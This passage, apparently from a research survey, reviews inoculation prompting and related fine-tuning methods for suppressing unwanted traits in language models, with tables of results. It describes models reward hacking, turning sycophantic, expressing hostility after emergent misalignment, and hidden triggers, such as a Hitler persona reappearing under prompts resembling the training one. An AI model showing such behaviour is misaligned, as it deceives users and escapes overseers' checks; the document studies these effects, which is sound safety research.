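Filtering remains a standard choice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal details from the pretraining text and then training the model further for safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers share filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery and biological weapons protocols, because none of them gains anything from having it in their data. The argument that a model should see bad examples is weak for such material, because the harm lies partly in what the model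 would know, and it would still learn this from labeled examples.

Both methods require a classifier to read the entire training set. Korbak and colleagues argue that this takes little compute compared with pretraining, since the classifier can be much smaller than the model. Changing the definition of bad text takes more compute, because the developer has to pretrain again. A reader of their forum post suggested trying out the labels in fine-tuning, where mistakes take little compute to fix, and pretraining with them only once they work.

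## Can asking for a bad behaviour during fine-tuning keep it out of normal use?

Labels and filters work best when each piece of text is either good or bad, but fine-tuning examples are often both. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune its support assistant on transcripts from its most knowledgeable staff, who insulted nearly every customer. A filter would delete the expertise along with the insults. A labeller would mark almost every answer "bad", leaving the model hardly any "good" ones to learn from. Inoculation prompting is a way to use such data. The developer adds an instruction such as "be rude to the customer" to the training prompts, fine-tunes on the unedited transcripts, and then runs the model without the instruction.

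Two research groups had this idea independently. According to their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, they learned of each other's work too late to combine the two projects, so they agreed on a name and released their papers on the same day in October 2025.

### Learning capitals without Spanish

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, introduce the method with two harmless traits. They took short maths problems and had a language model rewrite the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these answers, it picked up both habits and kept them on unrelated questions. To keep the Spanish out, they did the following:

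1. They put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left the questions and answers unchanged.
2. They fine-tuned the model in the usual way.
3. They removed the system prompt and tested the model on ordinary chat questions.

After fine-tuning with an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never capitalised. The model had therefore separated two traits that always appeared together in its fine-tuning data, which included no answers in capitalised English or ordinary Spanish.

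Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. The table gives the share of answers that showed only one of the traits, under two ordinary system prompts.

| Trait that the training prompt asked for | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals | English in capitals, when also asked to be concise | Spanish without capitals, when also asked to be concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
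| Neither | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

Keeping the capitals out worked almost perfectly. Keeping the Spanish out worked less well, since the intended combination of English and capitals appeared in 35% of answers under one test prompt and 75% under the other.

Unlike conditional training with two labels, inoculation prompting usually adds the prompt to all the training data. The developer then runs the model without it, a context for which the fine-tuning gave no examples. A low leak rate therefore depends on the model behaving there much as it did before fine-tuning, at least for the trait that the prompt named. The method needs no classifier or labels, only a sentence describing the behaviour, but the developer has to know in advance what to describe. It addresses behaviours that a model would pick up during fine-tuning, and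 these experiments don't show that it can remove one that the model already had.

Tan and colleagues also ran a version closer to conditional training. Half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When they fine-tuned a model on this mixture, it used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they put the Spanish prompt before only the Spanish answers, the model reliably answered in French. Here the French answers did show the model what to do without the prompt.

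### From capital letters to misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data can make it behave badly in general, which is known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start to express hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues induced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 with three datasets: one containing insecure code, one containing answers that exploited how a task was scored, and one containing only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

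A single training prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, though, and wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, probably because it described malice in general and not bad code. A developer who wanted secure code would need a different prompt or different data.

The wording mattered a lot. Prompts containing the word "malicious" brought misaligned answers close to zero, while "You are evil" reduced them noticeably less. The test was also mild, and a test of the same size failed to expose the fish-recipe model of Dubiński and colleagues. Tan and colleagues themselves found that prompts such as "You are evil" could bring the behaviour back after inoculation.

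Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, looked more closely at whether the model still learns the useful part of the data. One of their four settings was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that just returned the value expected by the one test shown in the prompt, then counted how many of its new solutions also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than before fine-tuning, even though every training solution was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it learned to follow instructions and write valid code from these examples without adopting the cheating.

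Another experiment, similar to the one with rude support staff, used training data of 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five prompts that asked for hostile replies lowered the model's harassment score below the main baseline's, and the model became slightly more persuasive. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply worked better than asking for a harassing one, while asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not work.

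In a third setting, Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high rating. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost by relying on mentions of ambience.

The main baseline in these experiments was a model trained on the unmodified data and given a safety instruction only during use. Inoculation generally did better, which for the operator hypothesis means that an instruction during use is a poor substitute for preparing the model in training. The inoculated models also needed no special prefix during use, unlike the labelled models of Prabhumoye and colleagues.

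### Choosing a prompt before training

Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which draw more of the bad behaviour out of the original model also tend to reduce it more after training when they are used during fine-tuning. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across the four cases they measured. A developer can therefore test many prompts on the original model and fine-tune only with those that draw out the most bad behaviour.

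They also sketch a theory that explains the pattern. Suppose a judge scores a model's rudeness from 0 to 100. Let $T_0$ be the original model's score without any special prompt, $T_s$ its score under the inoculation prompt, and $T^*$ the score of the training data. If training brings the model to $T^*$ under the prompt, its score there changes by $T^*-T_s$. If a fraction $k$ of this change carries over to normal use, the score without the prompt becomes

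$$T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

Suppose an assistant has a rudeness score of 2, the transcripts score 70, and $k$ is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the assistant's score to 70. If the original model scores 60 with the training prompt, training adds only 10 points, so the assistant ends at 12 in normal use. If the original model scores 70 with the prompt, the assistant stays at 2. A prompt that makes the original model ruder than the transcripts should reduce the assistant's rudeness in normal use.

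The same formula applies to the trait the developer wants to keep, so the prompt should change that trait as little as possible. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, with a prompt asking for brevity. The model learned nearly as much playfulness as in ordinary training and almost none of the brevity. When they used empathetic and playful answers with a prompt asking for playfulness, the model learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt had already produced much of the empathy that training was supposed to add. In the support example, an instruction to answer like a brilliant but rude engineer might keep the model from learning the engineering.

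How strongly a prompt elicits the bad behaviour is a useful but unreliable guide to how well it works as an inoculation prompt. None of the prompts elicited any reward hacking from the original Qwen 2 model, yet they still worked as inoculation prompts. With Mixtral, a worked example of cheating elicited no reward hacking but inoculated well. On a sycophancy task, three prompts elicited sycophancy strongly but did little to prevent it when used for inoculation.

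Real data usually mix good and bad answers, and the two groups disagree about which prompts work on such data. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on equal numbers of secure and insecure programs, with a trigger string in the requests for insecure ones. The prompt about a malicious, evil assistant did little to prevent the misalignment this caused. A prompt saying that the assistant was malicious only when the request contained an unusual token worked well, even though it didn't name the token. They concluded that a prompt has to be true of all the data. But Wichers and colleagues put prompts asking for cheating before an equal mix of cheating and correct programs, and all the prompts they tried on Qwen 2 worked.

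Models trained with inoculation prompts on data with no bad behaviour performed their tasks about as well as usual. However, the model trained on polite Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general, presumably because it had learned to ignore the prompt's request to be hostile.

In the discussion under the announcement, one researcher proposed putting a malicious prompt before the malicious examples and a benign prompt before the benign ones, which is conditional training with two labels in fine-tuning. Another commenter suggested using 10,000 malicious examples and only 100 benign ones, few enough for people to check each one thoroughly. Neither had tested the idea, but it would give the model at least some examples of the context it will operate in. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses a related approach, giving clean examples different prompts from the rest.

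### When the model writes its own training data

All these results come from fine-tuning on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so instructing it to cheat may also make it cheat more often, and the reward would then reinforce that cheating.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning in November 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *Inoculation Adapters* that MacDiarmid's team reported a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment from reward hacking. This is important evidence that the method works outside small experiments. But these are relative reductions, so without the original rates we can't tell how often the models still misbehaved. If 20% of answers had been misaligned, for example, a 75% reduction would leave 5%.

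Riché and colleagues also list the shift towards cheating strategies as a known drawback of using the method in reinforcement learning. A developer could avoid the shift by generating answers under an ordinary prompt and adding the inoculation prompt only for the training update. Wichers and colleagues proposed this for future work, and another group tested a version of it the same month.

### Explaining the behaviour away

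Tan and colleagues think an inoculation prompt reduces the pressure to learn a behaviour as a general habit. Fine-tuning raises the score of the next token in the training text in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose an English-speaking model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.001 without the prompt and 0.9 with it. The pressure towards Spanish is then about ten times weaker with the prompt. The prompt doesn't make the capitals more likely, so the pressure towards those remains strong.

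*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this using the link between rewards and probabilities in training with a KL penalty. If $q(y)$ is how often answer $y$ appears in the training data and $\pi_0$ is the original model, the reward that the data imply under the prompt is, up to a constant,

$$\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y\mid\text{prompt})}=\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y\mid\text{no prompt})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid\text{prompt})}{\pi_0(y\mid\text{no prompt})}$$

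The last term is the part of the implied reward that the prompt accounts for. If the prompt makes an answer 900 times as likely, the implied reward for that answer falls by about $6.8\beta$. A prompt that doesn't change the answer's probability leaves the implied reward unchanged.

This account predicts that the prompt's meaning matters, and in most tests it does. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo that closely resembled an effective prompt about faulty code but did not mention the faults, and it did not reduce emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the programming language C#, did much worse than instructions to cheat.

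Tan and colleagues tested this more directly by giving a meaningless prompt a meaning. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice". Bob still spoke Spanish, so the German had not spread. When they skipped the first stage, the same prompt failed to stop Bob from speaking German. The runs differed only in what the model had learned to expect from the prompt. In a similar experiment where Alice wrote in capitals, naming her in the prompt was less effective than asking for capitals directly.

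The prompt doesn't always have to ask for the behaviour, as one experiment with GPT-4.1 shows. The model named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before fine-tuning, and 25% of the time after fine-tuning on lists of numbers written by a copy that had been told to love owls. A training prompt saying that the assistant hated owls prevented this increase, but one saying that it loved birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the number lists had mainly made the word "owl" more prominent, in which case any training prompt containing the word could prevent the increase.

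### Tying everything to the prompt

A less favourable explanation is that a model that always sees the same sentence during training may tie everything it learns to that sentence, whatever the sentence says. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They define a behaviour as conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is substantially stronger with that pattern than across a varied set of prompts without it. In the formula from Wichers and colleagues, tying everything to the training sentence corresponds to a small $k$ for every trait. If $k$ is close to zero, the assistant loses its expertise as well as its rudeness when the prompt is removed.

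Riché and Warncke repeated seven experiments from the two original papers, mostly with small Qwen models, and added two kinds of training prompt. One kind was unrelated to the data, such as a remark that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. If these prompts also suppress a trait, explaining away can't be the reason. The other kind rephrased the inoculation prompt, often in thousands of ways. This keeps the meaning but varies the wording, so a trait that was tied to the exact words should return.

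The table shows how strong they judged the evidence to be for each effect.

| Training data | Irrelevant prompts suppress traits | Inoculation prompt also suppresses the wanted trait | Rephrasing restores suppressed traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capitals | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
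| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking in chat | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Programming with cheats | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Toxic Reddit replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

The loss of wanted traits is the most serious result for a developer. When the model was trained on playful French answers under a fixed request for playfulness, it lost much of the French along with the playfulness. Rephrasing the request recovered most of the French and brought back only a little of the playfulness, but in most other experiments the unwanted trait returned along with the wanted one. With insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment.

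Even switching from one harmless system prompt to another between training and testing reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant" showed significantly less of it than models trained and tested with "You are a helpful assistant". A researcher who compares an inoculated model with one trained and tested under the same prompt will therefore overestimate the effect of inoculation.

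These results seem to conflict with the toy experiments by Wichers and colleagues, where $k$ was close to 1 for most of the traits measured. The amount of training might partly explain this. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned on about 1,700 examples, while Riché and Warncke used about 10,000 in their version and found that irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more as the dataset grew. But the two groups also used different models, and the trend did not appear with the data in Spanish and capitals.

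Rephrasing isn't a clean test either, because it removes the fixed wording but may also slow down how quickly the model learns to connect the bad behaviour with the request for it. Riché and Warncke used a single training run for each condition. In the misalignment experiments, the "wanted" trait was itself a bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, so the two traits were hard to separate.

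They also point out that some prompts describe everything the data teach. The original model can then already produce the training answers, so it has nothing left to learn. It would score well on a misalignment test, but only because the fine-tuning had achieved nothing.

Riché and Warncke still think inoculation can work. When it works well, they think, the model quickly learns to connect the prompt mainly with the unwanted trait, and training then puts little pressure on it to learn the trait in general. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and the question is how selective the connection is. Riché and colleagues got a similar effect without a prompt by attaching a removable set of weights that made the model misbehave during training. This suggests the model doesn't need to read or understand an excuse for the behaviour, as long as something other than its permanent weights already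 produces it.

### Adding a prompt to a well-prepared model

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that conditionalization is not the whole explanation. The experiments used three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Two had gone through alignment pretraining, in which the developer curates the pretraining text to give the model good tendencies. The third had trained on unfiltered text. After fine-tuning without effective inoculation, 6.6% to 7.3% of the models' answers were misaligned. With a strong inoculation prompt during fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0.2% to 0.3%.

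Placebo prompts gave less protection, as the explaining-away account predicts. Some protection also remained when the experimenters restored the inoculation prompt during testing. If training had only made the misalignment conditional on the prompt, restoring the prompt should have brought all of it back.

The comparison is also relevant to unconditional suppression, since alignment pretraining aims to make a model behave well everywhere. Without inoculation, all three models became misaligned at nearly the same rate, so good pretraining data gave little protection against this kind of fine-tuning. The inoculation prompt helped all three by about the same amount. A rate of 0.2% is still one misaligned answer in 500, and the 95% confidence intervals extend up to 0.7%, or about one in 140.

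Early preparation may not be necessary for the conditional method either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* taught models to connect unsafe behaviour with an invented token before fine-tuning them on risky advice. One such model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time on questions like those in the training data, compared with 49% without the intervention. On other questions, the figures were 17% and 41%. But ordinary inoculation prompting did better than every version of the early method on questions like those in the training data, and about equally well on the others. These results don't show the clear advantage for early labels that Korbak and colleagues found in pretraining.

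### Behaviours that a prompt can't produce

If inoculation prompting works by making the bad behaviour unsurprising, it should fail when the prompt can't bring that behaviour out. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases, and inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in all of them.

In one case, a model was trained on French text written in a cipher, with an inoculation prompt meant to let it learn French but not the cipher. The model couldn't write the cipher on request before training, and it learned the cipher despite the prompt. In another case, a pretrained model without instruction training didn't follow the prompt reliably enough. The most worrying case was hate speech. Models with safety training refused to produce it even when the prompt told them to, so the prompt didn't account for the hate speech in the training data, and the models learned it.

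This limit matters because the behaviours a developer most wants to suppress are often those a safety-trained model already refuses to show. A prompt asking for mild rudeness may work well on the support assistant, but one asking for racial abuse may do nothing. Ordinary suppression doesn't have this weakness, because a filter can remove hate speech from the fine-tuning data whether or not the model would write it on request.

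Longer training may also make inoculation less effective. Wichers and colleagues found signs of this in preliminary experiments on reward hacking and toxic replies. They suspect that fine-tuning gradually overrides the model's original interpretation of the prompt.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, has been an especially difficult case. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praised the user and confirmed the answer. They then measured how often the model confirmed wrong answers. Telling the model in training that the user's solution was correct usually reduced these false confirmations, but the effect depended on the exact wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place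 of "Behave". Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes.

A model can agree with users less often without correcting them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) examined what models did instead of agreeing, on a rebuilt version of the same task. The experimenters tried 16 inoculation prompts in each of two positions, with four training runs per combination. Prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average, and the best one by 55.3. But in every condition, the model rejected the false answer and gave the right one less than 0.6% of the time. Otherwise, when it didn't agree, it refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided taking a position, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

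In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English prompt with a specially trained token. They also report failure on sycophancy, and on harassment, but their method worked on reward hacking.

The sycophancy result follows from how the method works. In the original task, the user was right in every training conversation, so the data contained no examples of corrections. An inoculation prompt can weaken the push towards agreement, but it can't show the model what to do when the user is wrong. If the developer had examples of good corrections, conditional training with two labels could do this by placing them after the "good" token, but so could ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples with no prefix.

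## Does the behaviour stay behind its prefix?

Most tests of inoculation prompting drop the training prompt and run the model with no system prompt or a neutral one. But a company that deploys a support assistant writes its own system prompt, which might well include "never be rude to the customer". If the developer fine-tuned the model under "be rude to the customer", the company's instruction contains the whole training prompt.

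Dubiński and colleagues used such prompts to test for conditional misalignment, which is misaligned behaviour that standard tests miss but that appears when a prompt resembles the training context. They found it after inoculation prompting and after two kinds of suppression that use no prefix: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, and training on harmless examples afterwards.

### A persona that returns with the training prompt

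One dataset teaches a model to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have. It contains 90 questions about things like a favourite composer, each with an instruction to put the answer between two markers. It also contains 3,000 harmless examples. A model fine-tuned on this data behaves normally until a question asks for that format, and then it sometimes takes on the persona.

To see whether inoculation could prevent this, the researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They asked each copy for its name 1,000 times under each of several system prompts. These questions always asked for the unusual format, and without it the models behaved normally. The behaviour measured below therefore requires two cues from training, one of which an ordinary user is unlikely to supply by accident.

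| System prompt during the test | Called itself Hitler, no inoculation | Called itself Hitler, after inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The training prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

Four of the ten inoculated models never gave the name without a system prompt. Inoculation failed in one model, which the researchers left out of the other results.

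The inoculation prompt cut the persona's rate from 31% to zero in models that had never trained with it, but it brought out the persona almost every time in the inoculated models, so the inoculation training must have created this trigger. The evidence about "be funny" is weaker, because that prompt more than doubled the rate even without inoculation. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the training prompt.

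The wide range under "be funny" came from models that differed only in their random seeds. A developer who inoculates one model therefore can't tell from someone else's tests how readily other prompts will trigger the behaviour.

Broader misalignment followed the same pattern, but much more weakly. On the eight everyday questions, 11% of answers were misaligned without inoculation and 6% with it, and restoring the training prompt raised the rate to 13%.

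A second inoculation prompt, which instructed the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have, gave a much sharper boundary. No model trained with it claimed to be Hitler by default, but about 90% of answers did so when the prompt was restored. Paraphrases that kept the meaning also brought back the persona, sometimes with quite different wording. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" from the prompt prevented this. However, some test prompts that didn't bring back the name still raised the rate of misaligned answers from 2% to as much as 13%, which a leak test based only on the name would have missed.

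### Misalignment under harmless system prompts

Tan and colleagues protected models against misalignment by training them on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", but related prompts could undo that protection. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this training with eight copies of GPT-4.1 and tested them under harmless system prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a direct, honest assistant" both led to misaligned answers. Such answers were especially common under a longer prompt about speaking plainly and not fearing to offend. Across the test prompts, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%.

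The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not become misaligned under the harmless prompts, so the insecure code must have contributed. The comparison can't show how much inoculation contributed, because it includes no model trained on insecure code without inoculation. In other experiments by the same researchers, such models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 36% to 58% of the time. Inoculation probably still left the model better behaved overall, even under its worst test prompts.

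The harmless prompt "You are a direct, honest assistant" differs from the training prompt only in its two adjectives, although the researchers describe the harmless prompts as bearing no resemblance to it. Many real system prompts begin this way, so a company might activate the trigger while trying to make its assistant more honest.

Varying the wording of the training prompts doesn't remove the problem either. In an older dataset, users ask for insecure code in many ways, always for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on it seemed safe in standard tests, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the everyday questions in a similar classroom request. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

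### Training on the model's own answers

In these experiments, the training answers were off-policy, meaning that another source had written them. On-policy answers are ones the model writes itself, as in reinforcement learning. Inoculation might work better with on-policy answers, because the model already gives them when prompted to.

To test this, Dubiński and colleagues used a system prompt that tells the model to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to respond to every other input truthfully and helpfully. They collected wrong answers from GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B and discarded any that contained a word starting with "a". Without a filter like this, GPT-4.1 would have had almost nothing to learn from its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and then asked it the eight everyday questions, none of which is trivia.

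With the trivia prompt back in place, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after on-policy training and 21.6% after off-policy training. The original GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers under this prompt, so training had spread the misbehaviour to questions that came with an explicit instruction to be honest. On-policy training did eliminate misaligned answers under two similar prompts, a request for "obvious" answers to trivia questions and a request for "right" answers.

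The researchers repeated the comparison with other models and data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the test used the training prompt or a close imitation of it.

| Model and training data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
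| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for a class | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for a class | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The results for Qwen3-32B make more sense if misalignment depends on how surprising the model finds the answers rather than on who wrote them. In another experiment, five models answered the same trivia questions, and the researchers sorted the answers by how probable the model being trained found them. When trained on the most probable answers, Qwen3-32B was misaligned 2.7% of the time under the training prompt. This rose to 15.8% with less probable answers. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate rose from 0.2% to 8.7%. Filtering a model's own answers can leave untypical ones, so the model may still find them surprising.

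Including the reasoning that led to each wrong answer also seemed to help DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate was 3.1% instead of 18.4%. But a version with the reasoning removed had a rate of 6.3%, so the reasoning explains only part of the improvement. Including the reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B, which stayed at 17.0%.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that these findings may explain why MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic got good results from inoculation in reinforcement learning, where the model trained on its own answers and reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning themselves. They also point out that inoculation failed to prevent misalignment when the Anthropic team rewrote episodes with an inoculation prompt and fine-tuned on them.

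### Suppression with a condition nobody chose

A developer who finds insecure code in fine-tuning data might dilute it with harmless conversations, without using a control prefix. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures. They then asked the models the everyday questions, both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

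GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 25.0% of the time under the coding prompt. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most 2.1% to 43.3%. When only 20% of the examples were insecure code, the rates under the coding prompt were still 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

The same thing happened when the researchers mixed bad security advice into DeepSeek-V3.1's training data. The trigger was a request that real users often make, to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner.

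A developer might instead train on the bad data first, then try to correct the model. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmless conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to almost zero in the standard test and to 0.41% under the coding prompt, about ten times the standard rate. That 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers collected from three models, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. This is much weaker evidence than the result for mixtures, but some misalignment also remained in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 after similar correction.

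Corrective training can become less effective as tests differ more from the training. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment in which MacDiarmid's team applied safety training with human feedback to models that had learned to cheat at tasks. Misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. The developers intended the training to make the models safe in general, but its effect depended on whether the situation looked like a chat.

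Training meant to suppress a behaviour everywhere can therefore produce a model that still shows it under a condition nobody chose, though this may not always happen. In the experiments on mixtures, the bad behaviour came from one narrow dataset with a recognisable format, so the model had an easy cue to learn. Insults in pretraining data appear in many formats, so suppressing them might leave no comparable trigger.

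Misalignment depended on context even without the harmless chat. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked coding. If we treat the coding prompts in the two experiments as comparable, suppression with 10% harmless chat cut the odds of a misaligned answer by a factor of more than 60 on ordinary questions, which developers usually test, but only about 6 on coding ones.

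Even fine-tuning on harmless data might make a model's misalignment depend on its prompt. *Alignment fine tuning induces conditional misalignment*, an informal replication, reports that Qwen2.5-7B became more misaligned under Qwen's default system prompt after fine-tuning on 10,000 benign examples. The project was short and tested a single small model, so other researchers would need to reproduce the result before a developer relied on it.

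A developer who chooses a control prefix knows at least one prompt to test and block, but may not know what to look for when the trigger comes from the data. Even with a known prefix, the Hitler experiment shows that similar prompts nobody thought to test can also trigger the behaviour.

### Showing the model where to stop

If ordinary inoculation puts "be rude to the customer" before every training example, the data fit several rules equally well. The model could learn to be rude only after that exact sentence, after any system prompt that mentions customers, or all the time.

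Stratified inoculation prompting, which *Don't Inoculate Everything* introduces, adds examples that contradict the broader rules. The developer keeps the inoculation prompt on examples that contain the bad behaviour, or might contain it, and gives different prompts to examples that are almost certainly clean. In one setup, the researchers wanted a model to learn French from answers that were mostly in capital letters. They gave the clean French answers four kinds of prompt:

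- a neutral request to be a supportive assistant
- an irrelevant fact about snow leopards
- an instruction to use only lowercase letters
- an order to reject the request for capitals, with that request quoted

A quarter of the 5,000 training examples, or 1,250, were clean. Only 250 of these, 5% of the total, had to be distinct, and the rest were repeats. The researchers tested this in five setups, with three training runs each and 16 kinds of system prompt. On average, the unwanted trait leaked about as little as in models trained entirely on clean examples, and the models kept more of the wanted trait than after ordinary inoculation.

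Clean examples that all had the same neutral prompt were enough to strengthen the wanted trait, but they reduced leakage only modestly. Using all four kinds of prompt reduced leakage further, even on kinds that had never appeared with clean examples. Repeating the same few clean examples also reduced leakage, but reliably strengthening the wanted trait required a larger number of different examples.

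In an ablation from *Don't Inoculate Everything*, the wanted trait reached 97% to 98% of its reference level across six setups, while the unwanted trait averaged about 20 on a scale of 0 to 100 without a system prompt. Capital letters scored only about 3 as the unwanted trait, but harmful financial advice scored between 26 and 34, with one 95% confidence interval running from 13 to 41. Some of this may be unrelated to the trigger, since models trained only on clean examples also score above zero. But the uncertainty is too large for a developer to promise that dangerous advice will appear only with the prompt.

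The method also depends on a classifier to find the clean examples. When the researchers deliberately put bad examples among the clean ones, leakage rose steadily and the bad behaviour became more common by default. Misclassifying clean examples as bad did little harm. It is therefore safer to keep the inoculation prompt on every doubtful example, much as a strict threshold is safer when labelling text as good or bad.

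Including clean examples under the inoculation prompt also makes that prompt less effective at bringing out the unwanted behaviour. This lowers the hit rate without raising the leak rate, so it suits a developer who never wants to use the behaviour. The experiments used only artificial pairs of traits and supervised fine-tuning, and they were set up so that clean examples were available.

### Taking the trigger away

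Inoculation adapters replace the training prompt with a small set of extra weights, which a user can't type. Riché and colleagues train one adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach a second adapter and train that one on the data containing both traits. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less towards learning it. The developer then discards the first adapter and runs the model with the second.

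To look for leftover triggers, the researchers used three setups in which ordinary inoculation had created them. They tested system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or concerned the same subject. A prompt can also draw out a behaviour that the original model already had, so they suggest a corrected measure. If $U$ is the rate of the unwanted behaviour under a test prompt $P$ or a neutral prompt $N$, the strength of a trigger is

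$$\big[U_{\text{trained}}(P)-U_{\text{trained}}(N)\big]-\big[U_{\text{original}}(P)-U_{\text{original}}(N)\big]$$

Suppose a prompt about typography raises the trained model's use of capitals from 2% to 12%, and the original model's from 1% to 9%. Training then accounts for only 2 percentage points of the trained model's 10-point increase. Riché and colleagues report rates in their main results without correcting for this, and ask readers to compare them with the original model's.

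The basic adapter created no new trigger in any of the three setups, while ordinary inoculation created strong ones. An automated auditor also held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models in two setups, looking for prompts that elicited harm. Under the most effective prompts it found, the adapter-trained models were not significantly more misaligned than the original models. The researchers call this weak evidence that no hidden triggers remain.

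The basic adapter also weakened the wanted trait more than ordinary inoculation did. One variant adds a small trainable gate that controls how strongly the first adapter acts on each token. It preserved more of the wanted trait but allowed some weak triggers. Another variant gates both adapters and kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary inoculation did. Its triggers were clearly visible, but still much weaker than those from prompts.

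Across nine setups and five model families, the adapters gave the best average combinations of keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were so wide that Riché and colleagues don't claim to know the size of the advantage. For emergent misalignment, the intervals within each setup are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if 480 answers to 48 questions were independent.

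With the adapter removed, the models could still show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt asked for it directly. Models trained only on clean data could too, though to a lesser extent. Riché and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning of any kind had weakened the models' earlier safety training.

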